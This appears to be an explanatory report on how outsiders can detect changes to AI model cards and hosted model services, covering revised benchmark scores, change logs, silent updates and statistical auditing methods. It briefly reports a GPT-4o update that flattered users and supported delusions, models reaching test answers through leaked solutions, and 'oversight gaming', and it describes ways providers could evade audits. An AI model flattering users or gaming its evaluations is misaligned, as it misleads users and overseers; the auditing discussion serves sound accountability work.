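A file hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Comparing hashes quickly shows whether a model card has changed since the last download, but not what changed or how much. A hash can also show that a saved copy is unaltered, provided someone independent recorded the hash when the copy was saved.

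Automatic trackers use hashes to detect changes on many pages at once. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded different hashes for OpenAI's page about the GPT-5.5 system card on September 2 and September 4. It counted one sentence removed and two modified, and rated the change "low severity". But its written summary made the change seem more important, describing OpenAI as removing links to posts about the Hugging Face incident and data retention, and shifting the emphasis to newer models.

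The links came from the "Keep reading" list at the bottom of the page, which changes as OpenAI publishes new posts. A post about Astra's safety appeared on September 3 and pushed the oldest one off the list. ConductAtlas's sentence-by-sentence comparison shows that the Hugging Face post was still there, one place lower. The summary was wrong about one of the two links, and neither was related to GPT-5.5.

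Trackers flag many edits like this because the hash covers everything on the page, including menus and suggested links. They can also miss important changes. The page in this example only links to the card, so OpenAI could have rewritten the card without changing the hash. An alert is a reason to look at the page, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a card is unchanged.

### The Astra announcement of September 3

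OpenAI first posted the Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, then withdrew it. Most people couldn't open it until almost two hours later. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, written for Fortune, Forlini (2026) compared archived snapshots of the post and found that the republished version had different scores on five tests. The first snapshot is from 2:23 p.m., and the first with the new scores is from about 5:20 p.m.

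| Score | First version | Republished version | Copy from September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
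| GPT-6 Astra, coding (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

In the republished version, Astra's reported rate of hallucination (misleading claims about its own abilities) was less than half the original figure, and its reported lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics had doubled. Few people had been able to load the first version, so most readers on launch evening saw the more favorable numbers.

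By September 5, OpenAI had returned the hallucination, ExploitBench and FrontierMath scores to their original values. Three changes on these five tests remained. Astra's coding score was 0.2 points higher than the original, and the two Claude models' health scores were 1.5 and 1.9 points higher. These changes helped Anthropic's models more than OpenAI's.

At least one more score probably changed. Vellum, a software company that reviewed the launch on its blog, lists Astra at 37.8% and Sol at 28.7% on GeneBench Pro, a biology test. The September 5 copy lists them at 37.1% and 32.3%, which cuts Astra's lead from 9.1 points to 4.8. Vellum also lists Fable 5.1 at 56.6% on the health test, as the first version did, so it probably copied its numbers from that version. Forlini doesn't mention GeneBench, so a reader who checked only the scores in her article would miss the change.

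The September 5 copy may not be final either. On the evening of September 4, Forlini gave Fable 5.1's mathematics score as 83%. OpenAI may have briefly changed the score, or she may have read Sol's score from the neighbouring column. Japanese and Filipino versions of OpenAI's announcement, both archived on September 10, give the older Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on the same test, up from 87.8% in the English copy of September 5. OpenAI probably raised the score between those dates, but translations don't always match the original. The Filipino introduction, for example, gives Astra 99% on one reasoning test where the English has 99.9%, so it is safer to compare copies in the same language.

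### How much one problem weighs

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small test, so a fall from 87.8% to 78% represents few problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the test has 43 problems, two of them public. Unless Epoch AI specifies otherwise, scores refer to the 41 private problems, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points. The scores in the announcement are consistent with a 41-problem test.

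| Problems solved out of 41 | Score | Standard error | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.6% | 2.4 points | GPT-6 Astra |
| 36 | 87.8% | 5.1 points | Claude Fable 5.1, first version and September 5 |
| 34 | 82.9% | 5.9 points | GPT-5.6 Sol, first version and September 5 |
| 33 | 80.5% | 6.2 points | GPT-5.6 Sol, republished version |
| 32 | 78.0% | 6.5 points | Claude Fable 5.1, republished version |

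OpenAI lists Sol's score as 83.0% instead of 82.9%, probably because someone had already rounded it to 83%. Sol's score temporarily fell by one problem, and Fable 5.1's fell by four.

The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the test had a different set of 41 equally hard problems. It equals √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. For 36 out of 41, this gives √(0.878 × 0.122 / 41), or about 5.1 percentage points. Roughly two thirds of the time, the score on a new set would be within 5.1 points of the model's true level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which covers an earlier version with 48 private problems, shows similar margins. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, plus or minus 6 points.

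Fable 5.1's two scores presumably come from the same 41 problems, so the choice of problems can't explain the gap. But a model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. If two runs under identical settings disagreed on exactly four problems, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either run, and all four would favour the same run one time in eight. The change could therefore be due to chance, though a different reasoning effort or harness would explain it just as well.

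Astra solved 40 problems and Fable 5.1 solved 36. On its own, this four-problem lead is decent but not conclusive evidence that Astra is better at this kind of mathematics. The republished version showed a lead of eight problems, which made the evidence look much stronger than either the first version or the September 5 copy supports.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for the hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI left the number of test items out of the card. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a fall from 4.2% to 2% reflects a difference of two answers or two hundred.

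### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI first told Fortune that it withdrew the post because of a bug in its publishing software, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said it couldn't disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. The last answer may be true, but the two earlier explanations make it hard to rely on.

A spokesperson said of the scores that most tests have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that the company made fixes to give its best estimate of the models people can use. This fits most of the changes, but it's a weak explanation for a drop of nearly ten points in a competitor's score. That drop is harder to defend because OpenAI states in the announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so 78% was wrong if Fable 5.1 really had scored 87.8% at some effort setting.

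Forlini writes that rivals' scores usually come from published leaderboards rather than OpenAI's own tests, but OpenAI says in a footnote that it evaluated all the Claude models itself for HealthBench Professional. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5. A change in how OpenAI handled refusals might have raised Fable 5.1's score, but Opus 5's score also rose, so something else must have changed too. OpenAI doesn't give a source for Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score.

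OpenAI's explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score are hard to reconcile. In this version of the test, a model tries to build working attacks on 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A single run can only score a multiple of 5%, so the original score of 5.5% must be an average over several runs. That is an average of 1.1 flaws exploited per run, compared with 2.3 for the revised score of 11.5%.

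OpenAI told Fortune it might return to 5.5% because the higher score, 11.5%, came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. In a footnote to the announcement, however, OpenAI says 5.5% is an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit. Customers using the "max" setting wouldn't face that limit, and Sol scored 11.5% "at similar settings" when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI's statement to Fortune makes 5.5% the fairer score, but the footnote suggests that 11.5% is closer to what customers get. Both explanations could be true if the longer run also used more reasoning. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times the higher one, so a careful comparison would quote both of Sol's scores.

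The footnote is the closest the announcement comes to a correction notice. In it, OpenAI discloses the 11.5% but doesn't say that it had published that figure as Sol's main score the day before.

### Was OpenAI improving its marketing or its accuracy?

Reuel and Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. They noted that a company can do this very quickly and it helps with marketing. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that some edits were unfavorable to Astra but concludes that the pattern "runs mostly one way".

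The evidence that OpenAI was trying to inflate Astra's lead is mixed. Of the eight changes Forlini found, four made Astra look better against the other models and four made it look worse. The favourable changes were larger in mathematics, which OpenAI promoted in the opening paragraph. But a company trying to inflate its lead would have had little reason to double Sol's hacking score or raise two Claude scores, and OpenAI reversed the biggest favourable changes within two days. Forlini was already asking about the numbers by then, so it's impossible to know whether OpenAI would have reversed them anyway.

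Carelessness is a more likely explanation than marketing. Different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and send them to a central team for publication, so someone could easily paste in results from the wrong run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, because the checkpoint, harness and grading often still change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test. OpenAI didn't, so readers have to guess why the score changed.

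Comparing versions can also distract from a bigger problem that they all share. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, and the published post gave 99.9%. The choice of harness made a far larger difference. TNW reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, got 99.9% with OpenAI's harness but 62.7% with its own standard one. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness. The announcement compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A fair comparison would use the standard harness for both models, giving 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. OpenAI mentions its own harness in a footnote but leaves out the 62.7% score.

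### What the change logs contain

Anthropic has included change logs in its cards since at least November 2025, and OpenAI keeps one at the top of the Astra card. The table leaves out typo corrections, new links and appendices for other models.

| Card | Change | Class | Did it affect a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New ARC-AGI-1 chart and a corrected account of the training data | Correction | Yes, the old chart was poor evidence of reasoning |
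| Claude Opus 4.5 | Statement that Anthropic still doesn't train on the model's written reasoning | Addition | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | "Models" became "frontier models" in a commitment | Correction | Yes, it narrowed the commitment as stated in this card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 53.1% to 53.0% | Correction | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp, 83.97% to 83.73% (one agent) and 86.81% to 86.57% (several) | Correction | No |
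| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp, 74.72% to 74.01% (one agent) and 82.62% to 82.07% (several) | Correction | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" risk became "very low" | Correction or new judgement | Yes, it changed a stated level of risk |
| GPT-6 Astra | More on the limits of the alignment tests | Addition | It weakened one |
| GPT-6 Astra | A chart deleted and examples of the model's reasoning added | Removal and addition | Impossible to tell from the log |
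| GPT-6 Astra | New HealthBench scores after a misconfiguration | Correction | No |

The most serious correction is in the Opus 4.5 card and concerns ARC-AGI-1, an older test of abstract reasoning that uses visual puzzles. Anthropic originally wrote that it trained the model only on the test's public training puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mix that also included public test puzzles. This undermined the original chart, which showed scores on the public test set, because the model might have seen some of the answers. Anthropic replaced those scores with scores on a semi-private set that it hadn't trained on. It dated the correction November 24, 2025, the day it released the model, so the error probably misled few people.

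Readers sometimes have to go back to an older document to trace a change, as with one commitment in the Opus 4.6 card. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised to write a report on sabotage risk (the danger that a model secretly undermines people's work) for all future "frontier AI models that clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. The first version of the Opus 4.6 card restated this as a promise about all future models exceeding Opus 4.5. Five days after launch, Anthropic added the word "frontier", saying it wanted to match the original commitment accurately.

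Compared with the Opus 4.5 card, the edit to the safety promise in the Opus 4.6 card looks like an honest but incomplete correction. The amended sentence still lacks the word "clearly", which makes the promise slightly stricter than the Opus 4.5 wording. Someone who compared only the two versions of the Opus 4.6 card would think that Anthropic had weakened the promise.

The word "frontier" mattered within a week, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 on February 17. Anthropic describes Sonnet 4.6 as not a frontier model and published a short analysis of its sabotage risk instead of a full report. The unamended sentence would have required a full report if Sonnet 4.6 exceeded Opus 4.5. It came close, scoring 79.6% to Opus 4.5's 80.9% on one coding test and 59.1% to 59.8% on another.

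The log for the Fable and Mythos card records a rating change from "low" to "very low". If the analysis behind the rating already supported "very low", Anthropic was correcting a slip. If the analysis supported "low" and hasn't changed, the company changed its conclusion without new evidence. The log doesn't show which happened, so the reader has to compare the analysis in both versions of the card and in Anthropic's latest Risk Report.

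The BrowseComp corrections are small, but Anthropic explains them well. A better detection system found that the models had reached some answers in unintended ways, such as through solutions leaked online. For the single-agent scores, Anthropic marked those answers wrong. For the runs with several agents, it blocked the leaks and reran the questions. Opus 4.6 still got eight of 11 right, and Sonnet 4.6 got five of 11. The models would probably have got some of the single-agent questions right on a second attempt, so the corrected scores may be slightly too low. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so other points on the same charts may still include answers reached in unintended ways.

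Because Anthropic prints the old and new scores, outsiders can check its arithmetic. Marking nine answers wrong lowered Sonnet's single-agent score by 0.71 points, which implies a test of about 1,270 questions. In the run with several agents, marking six answers wrong should have lowered the score by 0.47 points, but it fell by 0.55, or about seven answers. The discrepancy is harmless, but outsiders could not have spotted it if the log had recorded only that the scores had changed.

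Corrections also don't reach the places where people have already copied a score. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, the BrowseComp comparison with Opus 4.6 used 84.0% for Opus, which matches the score Anthropic had published. Anthropic lowered that score the next day.

### When a log leaves out the old values

The Astra log gives clear dates and reasons for changes but omits the old scores. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results on September 22, and the card now lists 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. The launch announcement listed 63.4, which was probably the card's old score too. If so, the correction raised Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. The announcement has no scores for the three other versions of HealthBench in the card, so a reader needs an archived copy of the card to learn how large the error was on those.

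OpenAI doesn't explain what it had misconfigured either. The new score is consistent with the card's method, which deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 drops 3.5 points to 64.7. But the error could have been in the raw score, and outsiders can't check that without knowing the settings.

OpenAI's reason for removing the chart is harder to judge. The chart was in a section on "metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. On September 9, OpenAI renamed and rewrote the section to separate such reasoning from "oversight gaming", where the model acts on it in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI said it had removed the chart, which compared metrics, "to reduce confusion". That is believable, since a chart that blurred the two could make harmless reasoning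 look like cheating, but it would also be a convenient explanation for deleting an unflattering result. The log doesn't include the chart's values, so readers would need an older copy to judge which explanation is more likely.

The other change of September 9 matters more to readers, and it makes Astra look less impressive. OpenAI added a warning to the model card that a lack of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". This applies to one of the main claims in the announcement, that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases. But the September 10 versions of the announcement, which is the document most customers read, still give the 0% figure without the warning.

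Benchmarks can also change after publication. Epoch AI's change log for FrontierMath is in some respects more detailed than either company's. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It had graded one incorrectly, so it regraded the existing answers. It corrected the wording of the other and reran it on every model that had scored above 10%. It named the models that got each problem right and gave the benchmark a new version number. In June, it released version 2 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and dropped seven problems from Tier 4. Version 2 scores aren't comparable with earlier ones, and OpenAI rightly labels its Astra result "v2".

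Even this log doesn't include the old scores. GPT-5.2 Pro got both repaired problems right, and each was worth 2.1 points on the 48-problem version, so its score could have risen by as much as 4.2 points. A reader would have to find an archived copy of the page to learn how much it rose.

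## Detecting changes to the running service

When a developer edits a card, readers can at least compare the old and new versions. But if the developer changes the product without updating the card, the documents don't record the change.

With ordinary software, a company picks a version, tests it and decides when to upgrade. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that hosted language models don't work this way, because the provider can update the weights, safety policies and servers without customers choosing to upgrade.

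| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 |
| System prompt | xAI's Grok ran on X with altered instructions three times in 2025 |
| Default reasoning effort | Anthropic lowered it in its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026 |
| Precision of the weights | Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, disclosed in 2024 that it compressed some of them |
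| Servers | Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to misconfigured servers in August 2025 |
| Model behind an endpoint | Google redirected a March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a May version |

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits. This reduces the memory the model needs and the cost of running it, but slightly changes its answers. Some changes aren't the company's decision. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that xAI blamed two of the Grok incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

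### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon found that it praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions and destructive plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that week got three different configurations, all called GPT-4o.

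In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the model.

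OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", so a customer relying on the original GPT-4o card would have had increasingly outdated information.

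The company promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. The separate "July" and "August" labels in its later card for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that it has kept at least part of that promise.

### Google redirects a dated endpoint

Google disclosed its change on the day it happened, but in a place that was easy to miss. On May 6, 2025, it released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kilpatrick (2025) wrote at the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a long post about coding, that the March 25 version "now points to the most recent version", so developers would get the improved model without taking any action. Google also updated the model card. The endpoint with "03-25" in its name kept working, but the May model now answered its requests.

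A date in an endpoint's name normally means that the model is fixed. Willison (2025) had released an update to his software to support the new name before he read that no update was needed. Others learned of the change when their products got worse. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people reported slower responses, more hallucinations and failures in their internal tests. One had spent a long time building a legal-text comparison tool on a March version. Techzine reported that the new version also disrupted an app for trauma survivors.

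Google's description of the May model as improved was probably right for coding but too broad. *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that when the next version came out in June, Kilpatrick said it closed the gap on "03-25 regressions". Customers who used the March model for other work did need to take action, at least by testing their products again.

Anyone who knew to check the "modelVersion" field, which Google's API returns with each answer, could easily detect the redirect. Later in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer describes searching his own code for a mistake for hours before finding the May model's name in this field, though he had requested the March model. Recording the field takes little effort, and a program can raise an alert when it differs from the requested name.

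The redirect also didn't cover every March endpoint. On May 7, responses from the free experimental endpoint still named the March model, according to *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). Google soon paused free access to it, citing high demand. A forum member then found that the March model was still available through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. He sent identical requests with a fixed random seed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The March preview on Vertex returned the same text, token counts and probabilities as the experimental March endpoint, while the May model returned different ones. The match is stronger evidence than the difference, because a single model can give different answers on different servers.

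Google's customers had a similar problem in 2026. According to ModelsLab (2026), a vendor's blog, Google announced on February 26 that it would close the Gemini 3 Pro preview endpoint on March 9. This gave customers 11 days' notice, although Google had promised at least two weeks in its documentation. On March 6, the "latest" endpoint switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro. That switch is easier to defend than the 2025 redirect, because customers who use an endpoint labelled "latest" should expect the model to change.

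### Anthropic's faulty servers and the Claude Code complaints

Anthropic's problems with Claude in August 2025 were accidental, so it had no change to announce. From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests at 0.8% at first and 16% at the peak. Another bug put stray characters into answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the problems initially looked like normal variation, and that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which makes faults harder to trace.

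Users concluded sooner that something was wrong. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) is a developer's account of noticing worse edits, lost context and contradictions for weeks before Anthropic described the bugs on September 8. In that notice, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*, Anthropic said the bugs affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. This was accurate for most of August, but in the worst hour almost one request in six was affected.

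Anthropic published the full explanation on September 17, the day it closed the incident *Model output quality* (2025) on its status page. It said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but a dated account of specific bugs is better evidence than a denial alone.

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained about quality for six weeks, by the count in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This time Anthropic had changed the product deliberately, though it hadn't intended all the effects. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated April 23, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

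- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, so the model lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
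- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The weights stayed the same and the API was unaffected. A researcher who reran the model card's tests through the API would have found nothing wrong, while people using the same models in Claude Code got worse results. Monitoring a product therefore requires testing the product itself, including its app and default settings.

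Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is defensible if "models" means the weights. But it chose the lower setting, medium effort, to make waits much shorter, even though it had found in its own tests that the results were slightly less intelligent. To its credit, it told users about that change in a message inside the program. At first it couldn't reproduce the problems through its tests or its staff's own use, and it has since promised that more employees will use exactly the same build as the public.

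| Change | Began | Notice at the time | Public explanation of the problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | No proactive announcement | April 29, 2025 | 5 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro redirect | May 6, 2025 | End of a blog post | June 2025 | About a month |
| Claude Sonnet 4 routing fault | August 5, 2025 | None, accidental | September 8, 2025 | 34 days |
| Claude Code, lower effort | March 4, 2026 | Message in the program | April 23, 2026 | 50 days |
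| Claude Code, lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | None that Anthropic mentions | April 23, 2026 | 28 days |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | April 16, 2026 | None that Anthropic mentions | April 23, 2026 | 7 days |

Some of this delay was unavoidable, because Anthropic couldn't disclose a routing fault it hadn't found. But customers were using the affected products throughout and had good reason to want a warning that didn't depend on the developer.

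### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

Complaints are an unreliable alarm, because a language model often gives different answers to the same question and users can mistake bad luck for a change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a statistical test with four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. In their main experiments, they used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).
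2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, and as many from the service. That makes 250 answers from each.
3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart the two sets are.
4. Pool all 500 answers, relabel them at random as "reference" or "service", and calculate the MMD again. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.

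The formula for step three is:

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E is the average over pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got their best results with a k that counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of the 50 positions on average, as do two service answers, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the mixed pairs would match about as often as the others, and the MMD would be close to zero.

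The random relabellings mix the two sources, so they show how large the MMD can get by chance. If only 10 of 1,000 relabellings produce a value of 6 or more, the p-value is 1%, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the service differs from the reference. A small MMD is weaker evidence that the two are the same, because two models can differ in ways that hardly affect how often their tokens match.

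In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text). It was much weaker at detecting fp16, a mild form of compression. It had a more than 50% chance of detecting a short round of extra training, even when the training used code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

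### What the test found on hosted Llama models

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could produce the reference answers themselves. They flagged 11 endpoints as different from Meta's model. They accepted either full precision or fp16 as a match and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least five of ten repeated tests, so chance is unlikely to explain so many failures.

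Perplexity failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers were also less varied than Meta's, which could be due to different weights or a different sampling setting; the test can't distinguish between the two.

Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed a change likely to affect answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers published their code and data and didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

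These results are now more than two years old and shouldn't guide a choice of supplier today. They are still evidence that a familiar model name didn't guarantee that a supplier was serving the published model, and that checking was cheap. Among the audits for which Gao and colleagues give a price, the most expensive cost 93 cents.

A failed test also doesn't mean a service is worse. On a set of coding tasks, services that were further apart on the MMD tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate. Two models can be far apart because they fail in different ways.

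### Why a closed model can only be compared with its own past

Outsiders cannot run Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra on their own computers, so they have no trusted copy from which to collect reference answers. The best substitute is a set of answers from the same service at an earlier date, as Gao and colleagues also propose. The test then shows whether the service has changed since that date.

Comparing a service's answers over time can't show whether the earlier service matched the model card. If a developer tests one checkpoint, launches a weaker one and never changes it, every later comparison will find no change. The comparison also needs a baseline from before any change, which can't be collected afterwards. A business that depends on a closed model should therefore save answers to its own typical prompts in the first days after launch, along with the date and all the settings.

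A second host can provide another comparison, as Vertex AI did for Gemini. If two companies offer the same closed model and its answers differ between them by more than chance, customers have reason to ask both companies why. But the test won't show which company's version matches the card.

### Cheaper tests and their blind spots

Continuous monitoring needs a method that is cheaper than Model Equality Testing and raises fewer false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running the test every hour on one endpoint would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. False alarms are the bigger problem, because a test with a 5% false positive rate, run 8,760 times a year, would produce about 438 of them on a service that never changed.

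Their alternative uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some APIs return. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and compare the average probabilities over time. This costs 14 cents a year and can detect a single extra training step. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and reported a change only when their measure jumped at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights.

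None of the 37 was on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. This is decent evidence that those endpoints were stable in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT, where OpenAI updates models separately. The method also requires the provider to return probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, did so. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's API didn't offer them in March 2025.

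*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text a model returns. The method relies on finding prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens no longer appears in the responses.

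The researchers send each of five such prompts three times. If a tie is even and nothing has changed, the three answers to a prompt have a one in four chance of being the same. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so 15 very short answers are enough to reveal a change that breaks every tie.

They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change coincided with an entry in Together AI's public change log for January 29, 2026, when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. This match is good evidence that the method works on real services.

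The other seven detections are less certain. The rate may not apply to leading models, because the researchers chose cheap endpoints. They also counted only changes that lasted at least four days. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in full use for only about that long, so a similar update could easily go uncounted. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token wasn't visible. Many closed reasoning models show only a summary of their reasoning, so the method could fail on them for the same reason.

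Fingerprinting, by contrast, identifies which known model a service is running. Some methods are designed to ignore small changes, so they would be suitable for catching Together AI's redirect but not a new line in a system prompt. For agents, the choice of action may matter more than the wording of an answer. A customer would care more if an agent suddenly began to send emails instead of saving drafts than if its style changed. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore applies the MMD to the tools a model chooses in a set of standard situations.

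### Evasion, and the question of what changed

These tests work best when the provider isn't trying to evade them. Cai and colleagues tested evasion by mixing answers from a compressed model into genuine ones. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed under 20% even when every answer came from the compressed model, far lower than the median Gao and colleagues reported.

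Other simple checks also did badly. Programs trained to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a system prompt can make it give a different one. A provider could recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by writing their own prompts and keeping them private.

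Even an honest provider may decline to explain a change. Chauvin and colleagues asked several companies about changes the researchers had detected. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A statistical test gives the approximate date of a change and, at best, its size. It can't distinguish new weights from new server software or a new system prompt, or establish whether the change was deliberate. In the Claude Code case, outsiders could have measured a decline in March, but they couldn't have known about the bug that deleted old reasoning until Anthropic found and described it.

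### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation could replace some of this guesswork. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the operator of the computer can't secretly alter. The chip can produce a signed statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and a customer can compare this with a published hash without the developer having to reveal the weights.

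Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 chip running Llama 3 8B. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, from 971 tokens a second to 943, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Most providers could probably accept this, though a small model on one chip is a much easier case than a frontier model spread across many.

Purely mathematical proofs are much further from practical use. One system needed several minutes to prove a single result from a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a lighter method in which the provider and the auditor share the random seed used to choose tokens. The auditor can then check individual answers against a trusted copy of the model instead of comparing averages, but no outside auditor has such a copy of a closed model.

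The main obstacle to attestation is adoption. Providers have to install it, outsiders have to be able to inspect the software whose hash the chip reports, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Even then, attestation covers only what runs inside the sealed area. If Anthropic had attested the weights and software on its API servers in spring 2026, the attestations could have stayed valid throughout the Claude Code episode, because the faults were in the product built on top of the API. Attestation also confirms only that a service runs a particular file. To match that file to the checkpoint described in the card, the developer or an outside tester must have recorded the checkpoint's hash at the time of testing.

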